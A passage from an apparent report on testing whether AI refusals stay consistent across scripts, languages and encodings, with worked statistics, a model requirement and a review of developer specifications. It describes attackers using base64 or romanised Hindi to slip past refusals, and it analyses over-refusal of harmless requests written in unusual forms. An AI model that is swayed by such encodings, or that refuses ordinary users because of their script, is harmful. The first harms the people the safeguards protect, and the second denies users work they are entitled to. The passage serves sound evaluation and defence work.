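The ratio in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the form carries no information about intent. The following example uses invented rates. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and consider a million requests to a chat system and a million requests in Hindi:

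| | Rare encoding, among all requests | Latin letters, among Hindi requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests in this form | 20 (2%) | 900 (90%) |
| Harmless requests | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmless requests in this form | about 100 (0.01%) | 799,200 (80%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 200 | about 1.1 |
| Share of requests in this form that are harmful | about 17% | 0.11% |

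The encoding is strong evidence of harm because it raises the chance that a request is harmful from 0.1% to about 17%, but five out of six people who use it have harmless requests. Using Latin letters is almost no evidence of harm, even though the example assumes that people with harmful requests prefer them.

The result for Hindi doesn't depend much on comparing Hindi speakers only with each other. Suppose attackers worldwide had heard that romanised Hindi gets past refusals, so that 5% of all harmful requests used it, against 1% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would be 5. But if 1,000 in a million requests were harmful, 50 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones would be in romanised Hindi, so about 199 in 200 of the requests in romanised Hindi would still be harmless.

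By the same numbers, a system that refused every request in the rare encoding, whatever its content, would turn away five harmless requests for each harmful one. If it refused all romanised Hindi, it would turn away 888 harmless requests for each harmful one. A developer might accept refusing the encoding where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, but it is hard to think of a case that would justify refusing all romanised Hindi.

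However, if a system can read the request, the content is much better evidence of intent than the form. Suppose only one in a million people who ask how to boil an egg intends harm. Even if the encoding multiplies the odds by 200, the chance is still only 0.02%, and the system should answer. But if 1 in 10 people who ask an ambiguous question intend harm, the encoding would raise the chance to 96%, while Latin letters would raise it only to 11%.

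The 96% figure is right only if the encoding is as strong evidence of intent for this question as it is for requests in general, which is often false. People who ask about computer security handle encoded data at work, so those with harmless intent use base64 more than other people do. The likelihood ratio for their questions could be far below 200.

The ratio would also change once the system acted on it. If a developer made the system refuse encoded requests, attackers would notice and switch to another form, while programmers would keep pasting in encoded data. Suppose 18 of the 20 harmful requests disappeared. With 2 left among about 100 harmless ones, the chance of harm would fall from 17% to 2%, but the rule would still turn away the same 100 people.

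On balance, the argument for using form as evidence holds only when the form is rare, the request is still ambiguous after decoding, and the possible harm is severe. It doesn't hold for ways of writing that ordinary people use every day. A developer who uses form as evidence is making an exception to invariance and should state this in the requirement.

### What developers have published

Few passages in the published documents deal directly with translated or encoded text. The clearest is in OpenAI's 2025 specification, which lists content that models should not generate and says that providing it in disguised form, for example "written backwards, enciphered, in another language", counts as providing it directly.

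This rule governs what the model writes, not what it receives, but it still applies to many rewritten inputs. If a model must not give certain instructions in any form, it must not give them in reply to a base64 request either. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent behind the user's words as well as their literal meaning, and to refuse only when its rules require it. Together these passages imply that the form of a request should neither get a harmful request answered nor get a harmless one refused, but a tester has to infer this by combining them.

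OpenAI also made an exception that lets a model translate, summarise, classify or encode most kinds of harmful text that the user provides, as long as the model adds nothing new. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the text and that many other tools can translate or encode it. In one example, a user asks for a German translation of a question about where to buy cannabis, and the model should translate it.

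This exception would help the translator with a threatening letter, but it does not cover sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce. The model also may not fill in missing parts of instructions for something harmful, or correct them. That could be awkward in practice, because a good translator often has to guess what a garbled sentence was supposed to mean.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new edition of the specification, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to an earlier edition in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. Under the new edition, which has several more pages on context, models should use what they know about a user's history but not read too much into it. The same caution would be sensible for a user's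 script or spelling.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because the considerations in each all point to the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. Test prompts can have the same fault. If every request is either blatantly harmful or obviously harmless, a system can pass easily and still be erratic on the requests in between.

Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, and says the company may give Claude separate guidelines on specific matters, including how people try to get round its safeguards.

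A published rule also doesn't prove how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own developers' specifications and reports significant gaps between those specifications and the models' behaviour.

### Writing the requirement down

"The system should behave consistently in all languages and formats" is a fine aim, but nobody could test it. Unicode's security standard has a better model in its conformance clauses, which set out what a developer must do before claiming to follow the standard. There are clauses for the characters allowed in names, for confusables, for mixed scripts and for two other checks. Under the clause on confusables, for example, a developer has two options:

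- apply the method exactly as the standard describes it
- publish a precise list of the character mappings added or removed, and otherwise follow the method

The clause on mixed scripts works in the same way, except that the developer publishes a precise description of how the software's behaviour differs. A developer may therefore depart from the standard for good reasons, but must disclose that it has done so.

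A requirement for a safety system could follow the same pattern. Here is one possible version:

1. The requirement applies to a named version of the system, including its guard models and standing instructions, and to listed categories of harmful requests together with harmless requests on the same subjects.
2. For every transformation on the list, the system gives a request and its transformed version the same verdict whenever the model can recover the request from both.
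3. For each transformation, the developer either meets clause 2 without exceptions or publishes a precise list of them. Each entry gives the language or script, the category of request, and what the system does instead.
4. The developer names the version of any data or tool that defines a transformation, such as the confusables table, the transliteration scheme or the translation program.
5. The developer publishes the test, the pass threshold, and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

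An entry under clause 3 might read: "If a question about dangerous pathogens arrives in base64, the system asks for it in ordinary text before answering." This lets the developer treat format as evidence in one narrow area, and lets users and outside testers see what that area is. "The system may take extra care with unusual inputs" would be too vague, because no test result could contradict it.

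The words "can recover" in clause 2 leave a possible loophole. A developer could exclude difficult languages by saying that the model doesn't understand them. Testers should therefore measure comprehension separately from refusal, and they need to repeat the measurement for each new model. The developer should list as an exception any form the model can't read.

Conforming to such a requirement doesn't make a system safe. A developer could list forty languages as exceptions and still conform, just as a program can drop half of Unicode's confusables and conform if it lists every one it drops. The list would still let a hospital in Lagos see, before buying the system, that Yoruba was an exception.

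### A worked test

Suppose a developer promises that a Hindi request will get the same verdict whether it is written in the usual Devanagari script or in Latin letters. A tester prepares 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same themes, each in both scripts.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety-trained model is a poor tool for writing the prompts, because it tends to refuse to rewrite harmful requests or to distort them. They prepared every rewrite in advance and sent identical text to all the models they tested. They used machine translation where they could, since it has no safety filter.

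For romanised Hindi, it would be better to have Hindi speakers type the requests in their own way than to apply a formal transliteration scheme, and to have other Hindi speakers confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

The tester then sends all 2,000 prompts and records whether the system refuses. The numbers below are invented:

| Verdicts on each pair | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
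| Refused in both forms | 425 | 12 |
| Refused only in Devanagari | 30 | 8 |
| Refused only in Latin letters | 24 | 38 |
| Answered in both forms | 21 | 442 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Adding the rows shows that the system refused 91.0% of the harmful requests in Devanagari and 89.8% in Latin letters. For the harmless requests, the rates were 4.0% and 10.0%. The harm gap therefore fell from 87.0 to 79.8 points.

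The tester can use McNemar's test to check whether a change in one direction could be due to chance. The test looks only at the pairs where the verdict changed. If the script had no systematic effect, each of these flips would be equally likely to go either way. Of the 46 flips among the harmless requests, 38 were towards refusal. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 100,000 attempts, so the Latin letters almost certainly made the system refuse more harmless requests.

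The harmful requests had 54 flips, 30 in one direction and 24 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so there is no sign that the system refused fewer harmful requests overall in one script than in the other.

But the system's verdict changed on more than one in ten harmful requests. The test can't detect this because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. An attacker who used only Devanagari would get answers to 45 of the 500 harmful requests (9%), while one who tried each request in both scripts would get answers to 75 (15%).

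Some of these flips would have happened anyway, so the tester also needs a placebo, such as the Devanagari prompts with an extra space at the end. Suppose the extra space changes 15 verdicts on harmful requests (3.0%) and 10 on harmless ones (2.0%). The excess flip rates are 10.8 − 3.0 = 7.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 9.2 − 2.0 = 7.2 points for harmless ones.

### Setting the threshold

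The developer should fix the pass threshold before running the test. A non-significant result on McNemar's test should not count as a pass, because small tests are less likely to detect a real difference. With only 50 harmless requests and similar proportions, four might flip towards refusal and one the other way. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the system would pass without having improved.

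A better rule is that the system passes only if the whole range of plausible values lies within the limit. For a change in the refusal rate, with b flips in one direction, c in the other and n pairs, an approximate 95% interval is:

**(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

For the harmless requests, this is (38 − 8)/500, or 6.0 points, plus or minus 2.6. Suppose that the developer promised to keep changes in the refusal rate within 5 points in either direction, and excess flips below 3 points:

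| Condition | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal rate within 5 points | −4.1 to +1.7: pass | +3.4 to +8.6: fail |
| Excess flips below 3 points | 4.7 to 10.9: fail | 4.4 to 10.0: fail |

The intervals for excess flips are rough because they treat flips under the placebo and under transliteration as independent. The system fails three of the four conditions. A test that measured only refusal rates on harmful requests would have used just the top left cell, and the system would have passed.

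By the same calculation, with 100 pairs and the same proportion of flips, the interval for the change in refusals would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate. The system could then not pass a limit of 5 points even if its flips cancelled out exactly. The 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that Zhang and colleagues used would therefore be too few to test that limit.

Their intervals for the harm gap treat the harmful and harmless requests as separate samples, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart are different prompts. Here too, the tester has to combine the harmful and harmless results as independent estimates, but can pair the two forms of one request. The fall of 7.2 points in the harm gap then has an interval from about 3.3 to 11.1.

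The limits should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe. If an answer could help someone build a weapon, a developer may want to show that rewriting flips fewer than 1% of refused requests to compliance. To be 95% confident of that, the tester needs to find no flips in about 300 pairs where the system refuses the original request.

The harmless requests in this test share their themes with harmful ones, so a system will refuse more of them than it would in ordinary conversations, most of which are nowhere near a sensitive subject. The limit of 5 points for harmless requests is therefore looser than the 0.38 points by which one of Anthropic's safeguards raised refusals in such conversations.

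A developer who tests many forms will also see some failures by chance. If a system had no real differences across 20 combinations of language and script, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still find at least one difference about 64% of the time, if the tests were independent. The developer can set a stricter level for each test, or use new prompts to repeat the tests that fail.

The example assumes that every reply is either a clear refusal or a relevant answer. Real replies can also miss the point of the request, and a judge model still has to classify them. Zhang and colleagues counted such replies as refusals, but for this test it would be better to report them separately. If the system had misread 40 of the romanised requests, it would look overcautious if those replies were counted as refusals and dangerous if they were counted as answers.

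Judge models can also be less accurate on text in Latin letters, making them record flips that didn't happen. The paired design makes these errors easier to correct. Only 100 of the 1,000 pairs show a change, so a Hindi speaker could read all 200 replies in a day or two and correct the table.
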